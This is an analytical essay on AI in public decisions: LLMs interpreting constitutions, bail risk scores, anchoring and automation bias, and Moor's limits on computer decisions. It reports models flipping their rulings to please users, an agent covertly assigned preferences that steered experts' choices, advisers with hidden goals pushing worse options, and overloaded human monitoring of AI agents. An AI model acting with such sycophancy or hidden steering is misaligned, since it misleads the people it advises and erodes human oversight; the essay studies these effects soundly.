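Pruss and Allen accept, for the sake of argument, that an LLM might predict very accurately how ordinary people understand a text. They argue that judges would still have to decide which context counts. Their example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, a textualist, held that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not fire a woman for the same thing. Justice Alito, also a textualist, replied that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way. A model could estimate what people in 1964 thought the law meant, but it could not determine whether their expectations should limit how judges read its words.

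Pruss and Allen add that ordinary meaning is not a fact that can be measured. Leading textualists define it as what a hypothetical *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable takes a value judgment. In their view, Engel and McAdams picked a survey as the right answer and adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced it, rather than discovering the meaning of "vehicle."

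Their last objection is that a judge who simply adopted the public's reading, whether from a poll or a model, would not be doing a judge's job. Removing the judge's bias is not enough, since flipping a coin would do that too. This is a good reason for judges to keep the decision, but it does not count against Newsom's proposal, which leaves the decision with them and uses LLMs as one source of evidence among several. Pruss and Allen expect judges to use LLMs this way and to treat their output as no more definitive than a dictionary.

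Whether LLMs would make judges more objective is still disputed. Pruss and Allen concede that if every judge used the same model and the same prompt, individual quirks would matter less. But they argue that the developers' choices would then influence every case, and that judges who are free to choose will go "LLM shopping" for the answer they want. Shopping seems the more immediate danger, since no common prompt exists. Publishing every prompt and answer would help the losing party expose it, but only if the judge also disclosed the attempts that gave unwanted answers.

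### Two Supreme Court cases, four instructions

Coan and Surden went further and asked two LLMs, GPT-4 (through ChatGPT) and Claude 3 Opus, to decide two of the most divisive recent questions in American law. The question in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

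Each model had to play a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion, based on the law as of 1 June 2022, that began with a clear yes or no. The researchers used four versions of the instructions about method. The first named no method, the second asked for a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach like that of Justices Brennan and Marshall, and the third simply asked for originalism. The fourth described originalism at length. Under that description, the original meaning settles a question only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, a justice may consider precedent, the structure of the constitution and moral reasoning.

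The two models gave the same answer every time.

| Instruction | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short version | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long version | Yes | Yes in the article's table, no in its text |

The article is inconsistent about the last answer, but the abortion column is clear enough. Both originalist instructions describe positions that real originalists hold, and switching between them reversed the result.

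When given no method, both models followed the precedents then in force. The Supreme Court departed from those precedents, ending the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and ruling against race-conscious admissions in 2023. The models were not necessarily wrong, since several justices dissented in each case.

Coan and Surden then gave each model standard arguments against its answer and asked it to rewrite the decision. For example, if a model had supported abortion rights, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that most states banned it when the Fourteenth Amendment passed, and that state legislatures have more democratic legitimacy than justices. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden attribute this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

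A judge should be open to persuasion without always agreeing with the last speaker. But the test cannot fully separate persuasion from sycophancy, because at the second stage the models received only one side's arguments and an instruction to rewrite. A fairer test would present both sides' briefs together and vary their order. Coan and Surden call their simulation illustrative and say that a robust one would include the briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries. Companies have also released much stronger models since.

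### Moving the judgment elsewhere

Coan and Surden conclude from this that a court using an LLM still has to make value judgments, but makes them when it chooses the model, describes the method, decides whether to offer counterarguments and picks which answer to accept. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". If the court specifies nothing, the model's training supplies the missing judgments.

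In the admissions case, both models rejected affirmative action when told to be originalists, even though, according to Coan and Surden, there is a fairly strong consensus among scholars that it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Coan and Surden suspect that the models had learned to associate originalism with conservative politics, although they cannot confirm this. If they are right, a judge who asks a model for an originalist analysis may get an answer based on that political association rather than on historical evidence.

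They are right that the judgment does not disappear, but it matters a great deal when and how judges exercise it. If a court published one instruction on method before it knew which cases were coming, its judges could no longer switch methods to suit a result, much as a bail committee's grid limits a judge who would like to make an exception. That would achieve some of what supporters hope for. If each judge instead wrote a private prompt after reading the briefs, judges would keep the freedom to switch methods, and their use of it would be harder to see.

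### A lean towards the challenger in Italy

Bignotti and Camassa tested whether GPT-4 Turbo leans consistently in one direction. They used 17 rulings from 1975 to 2023 on abortion, assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and the end of life. They asked the model to argue its own position on each case five times, and measured how close its arguments were to those of the applicant, the Court and the state.

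For this they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained it on pairs of legal arguments, labelled by hand, so that opposing arguments would lie far apart. The distance between two vectors **A** and **B** is

distance = 1 − (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The table gives the average distance from GPT-4's arguments when the model had the full description of the case.

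| What the Court decided | To the applicant | To the Court | To the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the challenge | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Upheld it in part | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Rejected it | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Declared it inadmissible | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 stayed close to the applicant's position even when the Court rejected the challenge. It also tended to argue for one value without weighing it against others. On embryo research, for example, it did not consider the trade-off between protecting embryos and advancing science. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it encouraged the model to take a single definite position.

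Bignotti and Camassa interpret the pattern as a progressive bias, but the model could instead be favouring whoever challenged the law. The results would look much the same either way, because the applicants in these cases usually took the progressive side. The researchers also tried a shorter description to remove hints about the parties' views, but it still framed the constitutional question as the challenge had. Testing the model on cases in which conservatives challenge a progressive law would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either bias would be a serious fault in a model that advises a court.

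### Models compared with judges

Direct comparisons with judges come from other areas of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges were more easily swayed by the legally irrelevant details. According to a newspaper column reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this difference could show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom.

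In constitutional review, a model's tendency to follow precedent may matter more than its tendency not to be swayed by sympathy. Following precedent makes the law predictable, but some of the most admired constitutional rulings departed from precedent. In 1954, a model that gave it great weight might well have upheld racially segregated schools.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* supports the claim that AI is more consistent. When 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude chose sentences in two fictional criminal cases, the models' sentences varied significantly less. But as with the kidney dilemmas, this compares many people with a few systems. Consistency is also more clearly a virtue in sentencing, where two offenders who did the same thing should get similar terms, than in a constitutional case that may come up only once.

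Research lags behind model releases. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by models, laypeople and legal professionals to study the tension between following rules and doing justice, but they tested the older models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Posner thinks LLMs are already influencing legal decisions but are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of one of his lectures, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

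### Would a better model give stable answers?

Better engineering could reduce some of the instability. A court could keep one version of a model instead of relying on a commercial service that changes every few months. It could also run each question many times and publish the range of answers. Better training may stop a remark about the colour red from affecting an answer about tomatoes, and may reduce sycophancy. Lawrence Lessig, who moderated the Harvard panel, asked whether the faults came from the way companies deploy LLMs, and whether judges need a system built for them.

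Other changes in the answer are legitimate. An originalist and a living constitutionalist can reach different conclusions about abortion, and a model that ignored the difference would be a poor guide to either method. A useful test would therefore check that reordering the briefs or adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the answer, and that changing the interpretive method can.

A consistent answer isn't necessarily a good one either, because a model could pass any test of consistency by always siding with the challenger. In all five runs on the Italian cases, GPT-4's arguments were, on average, closest to the applicant's.

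Chen suggests that if many models agree across different prompts and conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. Coan and Surden similarly think that LLMs might help to sort routine constitutional cases from hard ones. For this, the models would have to agree with each other and also give the same answer under different methods of interpretation. ChatGPT and Claude agreed about abortion under every instruction, but their answer changed with the method. To get a single answer in a case like that, a court's judges would first have to agree on how to read the constitution, which is often what they are arguing about.

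## How a recommendation changes the human decision

Most proposals for using AI in public decisions leave the final decision to a human. A prosecutor still signs the charge, a surgeon accepts the liver and a judge rules on the law. This protects those affected only if that person rejects bad recommendations and follows good ones. Studies in courts, clinics and offices have tested how well people do this, with mixed results.

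### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards the first answer they see. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood or their professional judgment.

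Judges also anchor on recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on American sentencing guidelines, which officials sometimes miscalculated. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected sentences, even though the errors contained no information about the offender.

An official anchored by a recommendation may still study the case carefully but from a bad starting point, whereas an official with automation bias checks less. When 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid, the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with it, according to The Transmitter. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone who would otherwise have searched the whole image could plausibly search less carefully when the software marks nothing.

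### A randomised trial of a bail score

The best test of a recommendation in a real court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges used the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool with the public formula. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. At the first hearing, a judge either released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the risk scores and a recommendation based on them. The researchers knew the tool's recommendation in every case, so they could measure how often judges agreed with it without seeing it.

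| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 70% | 76% |

The recommendation moved the judge slightly toward harsher decisions in some cases and more lenient ones in others, and the total amount of cash bail hardly changed. Even when the judge saw the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about a quarter of cases.

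It is harder to tell whether the changes were improvements, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved without it. Randomisation partly solves this problem, because the two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature bond. Suppose that in 100 cases without the recommendation the judge releases 60 people who behave well and 15 who don't, and that in 100 cases with it the figures are 63 and 12. The judge has made three fewer mistaken releases and must also have set needless bail for three fewer people, since three more of those who would behave well were released. Errors have fallen by six per 100 cases, even though nobody can say which of the people given cash bail did not need it.

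In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rate between judges who had the score's recommendation and judges who decided alone, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new arrest for violence.

No court let the score decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. Even so, it would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions, especially for non-white people, and it showed no clear advantage in spotting people who would go on to miss court or offend. Whether the judge or the score is preferable depends on how bad each error is. For violent arrests, the judge alone came out ahead if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to spot someone who is later arrested for violence. For missed hearings, the ratio had to be at least 1.63.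 The score alone did not come out clearly ahead at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, to decide each case from the facts that go into the score, and it too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file, because Llama 3 never saw one, whereas the judge conducted the hearing. The recommendation was harsh partly because of the county's rule for converting scores into recommendations, and a more lenient rule would have caused less needless bail. The trial data were interim and came from one county.

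### Cover against blame

A judge who releases somebody who then commits a violent crime may read about it in the newspaper, but a judge who detains somebody harmless will probably never find out. A recommendation to release can change that imbalance, because if the release goes wrong, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation.

Albright tested this idea using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they set no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same. If a recommendation matters only because of the information it gives judges, those who already used the ratings should not have changed their decisions.

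Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent relative to high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings, because the new policy also required judges to consider the ratings. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright attributed a rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself in cases near the borderline between moderate and high risk. Albright also checked people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

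This fits the theory that judges wanted cover, but a judge might also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or followed it to save effort. The effect is large compared with the rest of the evidence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed studies of AI and judges and found that such tools have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. One possible reason for the difference between Kentucky and Dane County is that Kentucky's recommendation protected judges who wanted to be lenient, while the tool in Dane County was often harsher than the judge, and judges need less protection when they are harsh.

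The cover that a recommendation gives officials can be useful when fear of blame makes them too severe. But it would equally protect an official who follows a bad recommendation, and designers can remove it as easily as they add it. Albright cites Hausman's study of the American immigration authority ICE, whose release rate fell by 50 percent after its software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

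### Selective override

Officials may depart from a recommendation more often for some people than for others. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score for the risk of reoffending. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

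Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised the score, but judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores indicated. Judges have long regarded young people as less culpable, and on that view a sentence should reflect culpability as well as the risk of reoffending, while the score measured only the risk. A study that compares judges with an algorithm on reoffending alone will count this leniency as error and therefore overstate how often judges are mistaken.

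Other overrides are harder to defend. Albright cites research suggesting that officials respond differently to the same algorithm depending on a defendant's socioeconomic status, much as triage nurses' overrides favoured white patients. Human involvement alone also doesn't make an override more likely to be right. In Dane County, seeing the recommendations did not make the judge significantly better at choosing which ones to reject.

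### Fatigue and loss of skill

A person who reviews recommendations all day gets tired, and software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can read them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from several fields, describes *alert fatigue*, in which staff who receive too many warnings begin to ignore important ones. It adds that detailed explanations can make matters worse, because an overloaded doctor who has more to read may trust the output as a shortcut.

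*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines an extreme example, the supervision of AI agents that do much of the research at AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them all at that pace would take almost two years. A prosecutor's office works on a far smaller scale, but its supervising lawyers won't read any faster if software drafts charging memos in seconds. Management researchers call the number of subordinates one person can supervise properly the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to set an equivalent limit for AI agents, and a lower one for more sensitive work.

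Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the doctors' skill did decline, it declined within months, even though they were experienced. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for prosecutors or judges.

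### Human and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision, and combinations did better on creative tasks. Working together tended to help when the human alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

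Some arithmetic shows why a good reviewer can make a good system worse. Take yes-or-no decisions that have a right answer. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the official catches, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that the official mistakenly rejects. The official reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

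Suppose an official reviewing an AI system's recommendations corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 4 percent of the correct ones. If the system gets 200 cases in 1,000 wrong, the official fixes 120 and adds 32 errors, leaving 112. If a better system gets only 50 wrong, the same official fixes 30 and adds 38, leaving 58, more than the 50 the system would have made alone. As systems improve, officials have to overrule them more selectively to remain useful.

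Most of the AI in those experiments is now old, and later studies include at least one clear success. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps security analysts sort the suspicious emails that employees report. Analysts who used it were 77 percent more accurate than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute. Microsoft was testing its own product, but the result is plausible. The agent put the most suspicious messages first, so analysts spent their time on the messages most likely to be attacks. An email also either is an attack or isn't, and an analyst who doubts the software can open the message and look. Few decisions in a prosecutor's office have such a definite answer or are so easy to check.

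### The agent with a hidden preference

Many public decisions have two defensible answers, and nobody can count errors. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether the person's or the AI agent's preference prevails in such cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite its finding that, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Anthropic, which makes the agent, published the trial in October 2026.

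The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies. Each used the coding agent Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for farmers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two comparison methods to use, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

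Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which side the agent favoured for each choice. The agent had secret instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants matched the agent's preference on the four analytical choices 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent leaned towards it, a difference that could be due to chance. But 82 percent of the final recommendations could be predicted from the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. So the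 agent influenced the outcome mainly through the steps leading up to it. This matters for public offices because officials usually sign off at the end of the process. For example, a surgeon who accepts a liver for the patient at the top of the list had no part in choosing the five-year limit that put the patient there.

Most participants did not seem to notice. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Like the estate agents, they had good reasons to offer and may even have believed them. A court or supervisor who read only those reasons could not have known that a coin flip had decided the matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) discusses what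 this means for human oversight of AI-assisted work.

The trial was small, the cooperative was invented, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, as KIberblick points out. The participants weren't wrong to agree, since both options were reasonable. The agent also improved their work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. An office that banned such agents to protect its independence might get more independent judgments but worse analysis.

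An adviser with a hidden goal is a more serious case than an honest agent with a random preference. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. They raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points for financial problems and up to 20 points for emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of the people who received this bad advice still called the adviser helpful. The participants were not experts and had no duty to check the advice, so officials might resist it better, but the experiment suggests that user satisfaction is a poor test of whether advice is sound.

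### When the human adds something

An official is most useful when they have information the system lacks. The judge in Dane County heard the lawyers, and a triage nurse can see the patient. An official who sees only the file the software uses has less to add, and some of their overrides will be random error. Before introducing a tool, an office could ask its staff what they learn about cases that is never entered in the database, and arrange their work so they spend their time on that information.

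This takes time and some willingness to disagree. Aviation researchers use the term *authority gradient* for a gap in rank or experience so steep that the junior person doesn't speak up. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to delegation involving AI, though they are mainly concerned with AI agents that are too reluctant to challenge an instruction. A new prosecutor may be just as reluctant to challenge an expensive system that the head of the office chose. Staff will learn to agree with the software if managers question them every time they override it and never when they accept its recommendation.

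Officials also need to find out when they were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people cannot judge where an AI system is strong or weak without meaningful feedback on performance. Officials get little such feedback in their ordinary work. A bail judge hears about some of the people who offend after release, but never learns which of the people kept in jail would have behaved well.

One remedy is to plant errors for reviewers to catch. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows. They propose that AI companies do the same by inserting flawed proposals and measuring how many the human reviewers reject. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. A prosecutor's office could run one on closed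 cases, so that no real suspect would be at risk, for example by adding a memo that ignores an unlawful search. People behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch.

### Ways of presenting advice

The obvious defence against anchoring is to ask officials to decide before they see the recommendation. Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first seems to make people less likely to follow the AI without making them better at telling when it is right, so it helps only if the AI is not much better than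 they are.

Having officials record an answer before they see the AI's view may not secure their independence if the AI can argue. In the trial with the coding agent, participants who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it favoured the other side than if it agreed with them. People might stick to a written answer on the record more than to a remark in a conversation, but the trial did not test that. Recording the first answer would also let a supervisor see when an official changed their mind.

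The trial's researchers suggest that an agent could present the strongest case for both sides, or ask for the user's view first, according to 凤凰网. Some evidence supports presenting both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues had two LLMs argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judge could not read. The judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. These questions had right answers, and the debaters could quote the story to prove their points. A debate over whether to charge attempted murder or aggravated assault can't reveal the right answer in the same way, but it would at least show the prosecutor that there is a choice to make.

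Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Confidence is useful only if it falls when the system is likely to be wrong, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test expressed confidence even when they missed emergencies. For a simple risk score, an uncertainty range based on past cases would be more trustworthy than a language model's stated confidence.

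An office could also show only the prediction, without a recommendation. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to an existing prediction changed many decisions, which suggests that leaving it out could matter too. A judge who sees "moderate risk" still has to decide what level of risk justifies bail. The drawbacks are that judges would be less consistent with one another, and those who want to release more people could not point to a recommendation to defend their decisions. None of the studies described here compared all of these designs on the same public decision, so an office that adopts one should run its own trial, as Dane County did.

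### Blame without control

Rules that require a human to sign off on an AI recommendation can leave that person responsible for an outcome they could not realistically have changed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

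A fatal crash in Arizona shows how this can happen and why fault is hard to divide. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone, so she was not blameless. But they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, and it is difficult to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works.

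In a public office, software recommendations can gradually reduce human review. An agency might introduce software to save time, then raise each official's caseload until they have three minutes for a file that used to take thirty. The official still signs it. Pistillo and colleagues cite work by the economists Aghion and Tirole on the difference between formal and real authority, which found that when subordinates prepare the options, the person with formal authority tends to ratify what they propose. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, the agency can say that a trained professional approved it. An official who wrongly rejected it would have to explain why they ignored the system. If the former Nevada County prosecutor's account is accurate, her office encouraged staff to take a risk with AI, and she bore a good part of the consequences.

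This seems to contradict the Kentucky study, in which a recommendation apparently protected the judge. The difference may be who is publicly responsible for the recommendation. Kentucky's was an official policy, so a judge who followed it could say they were following state policy. The person who signs an LLM's draft is its only author, and an office that never admitted to relying on the software has nobody else to blame.

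Better records would make blame fairer. If an office logs the recommendation, how long the official spent on the file and how many other files they handled that day, an investigator can tell a careless reviewer from one who had too little time to review the file, and can see who set the caseload.

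## The case for using AI where it decides better

If a system is accurate enough, an official who reviews its recommendations can add more errors than they remove. Insisting that a human decide would then harm some of the people the rule should protect. Supporters of AI decisions make a broader argument along these lines, in four steps:

1. A public decision exists to secure certain ends, such as saving lives or jailing only people who are dangerous.
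2. For some decisions, an AI system secures those ends better than the officials who would otherwise decide.
3. Refusing to use that system costs particular people their lives, their liberty or fair treatment.
4. So whoever refuses it owes those people a justification.

The people in step 3, such as the defendants in Dane County who did not need cash bail, are real even when nobody can name them.

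*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) uses the name "Better Decision Argument" for the view that people who demand a human decision for the sake of fairness or dignity really want a fair or respectful decision, which a machine might provide. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. It proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) goes further and argues that the law should sometimes require automation and sometimes prohibit human intervention.

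Step 2 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it varies by decision. A model predicted hospital admissions better than nurses at Mount Sinai, and an LLM was better at diagnosis than two physicians in the *Science* study. Lobel cites research by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools helped child welfare caseworkers and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. But in Dane County, following the bail score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

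Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests a way to test the claim. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and experts grade the work without knowing whose it is. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. This standard is fairer than perfection, but a program can do well on average and still fail one group of people badly. The test also doesn't compare the program with an official who uses it as an adviser.

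### Weizenbaum and Moor

Scholars were already arguing about this in the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, worried that its users thought it was intelligent (Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might get some of them right. But he argued that they should not be given these tasks, because they would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

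Joseph Weizenbaum gave two reasons for keeping some tasks from computers. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so nobody should yet give one a task that demands wisdom. The second did not depend on the state of the technology. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to the AI pioneer, Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but that its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns because it learns about the world differently from a person. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and that he feared patients in a machine's care would come to see themselves as mere objects.

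James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, replied to the book in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that only evidence can show how competent a computer is at a given task. He thought an outsider could be competent, since a computer that never gets a bacterial infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one.

The kind of evidence needed depends on the decision. Under *clear standards*, every decision is either correct or incorrect, so a bettor with a long record of picking winning horses hardly needs to explain the choices. Under *fuzzy standards*, as when a professor grades essays, it is hard to say which decisions were correct, so a record of results means less and the justifications matter more. Moor's example of a computer that could justify its decisions was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It applied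 more than 200 written rules and could explain how it had reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

The standards for judging triage are fairly clear, because some mistakes become obvious within hours. The standards for constitutional review are fuzzier, so on Moor's account an AI judge's competence would have to be assessed by the reasons it gives. That test is harder to apply now than it was in 1979, because MYCIN used the same rules to reach its advice and to explain it, whereas an LLM's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each argued both sides of the abortion question when Coan and Surden pushed them to.

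Volokh imagines an AI judge that would write the best argument for each outcome and choose the outcome with the most persuasive argument. He reasons that expert graders who find the argument persuasive have in effect concluded that the result is right. But readers can also find a good argument for the wrong side persuasive, and practitioners who worked with a covertly biased coding agent repeated its arguments as their own.

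According to Cox, human judges' stated reasons can also differ from their real ones. A conscientious judge who is unsure which theory of law is right may account for that doubt when deciding, then leave it out of the written opinion. If so, requiring stated reasons to match the real ones doesn't favor humans over AI in the cases where people most want an explanation.

### Three maxims and an exception

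Moor then asked which decisions computers should not make even if they are competent. He considered three rules and rejected each one.

| Computers should never make decisions that... | Why it seems right | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| humans want to make | People value the freedom to run their own lives, down to which shoe to put on first | A computer whose medical decisions would save many more lives |
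| humans make more competently | Nobody wants a worse doctor | Work so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence |
| humans cannot override | Science fiction is full of computers that enslave people | Self-driving cars that crash far more often when people override them |

Aviation has come close to the third counterexample. Lobel points out that airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. But holding an altitude has a clear standard, so an override that makes a plane drift is plainly an error, while a judge who departs from a sentencing recommendation may have a good reason.

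Moor concluded that people should use computer decisions wherever these serve human goals better, but that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by those standards, so they would have nothing left to check the computer against. He also held that humans remain responsible for asking what evidence shows that a computer is competent and why it is better to use it than a person. He warned that economic pressure could stop them from asking.

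Moor thought his exception would reserve few decisions for humans, because people rarely change their basic goals. But it also covers priorities among goals, and public decisions constantly raise questions of priority, such as whether a liver should go to the patient who will die first or the one who will gain the most years. Read literally, the exception reserves many more decisions than he expected.

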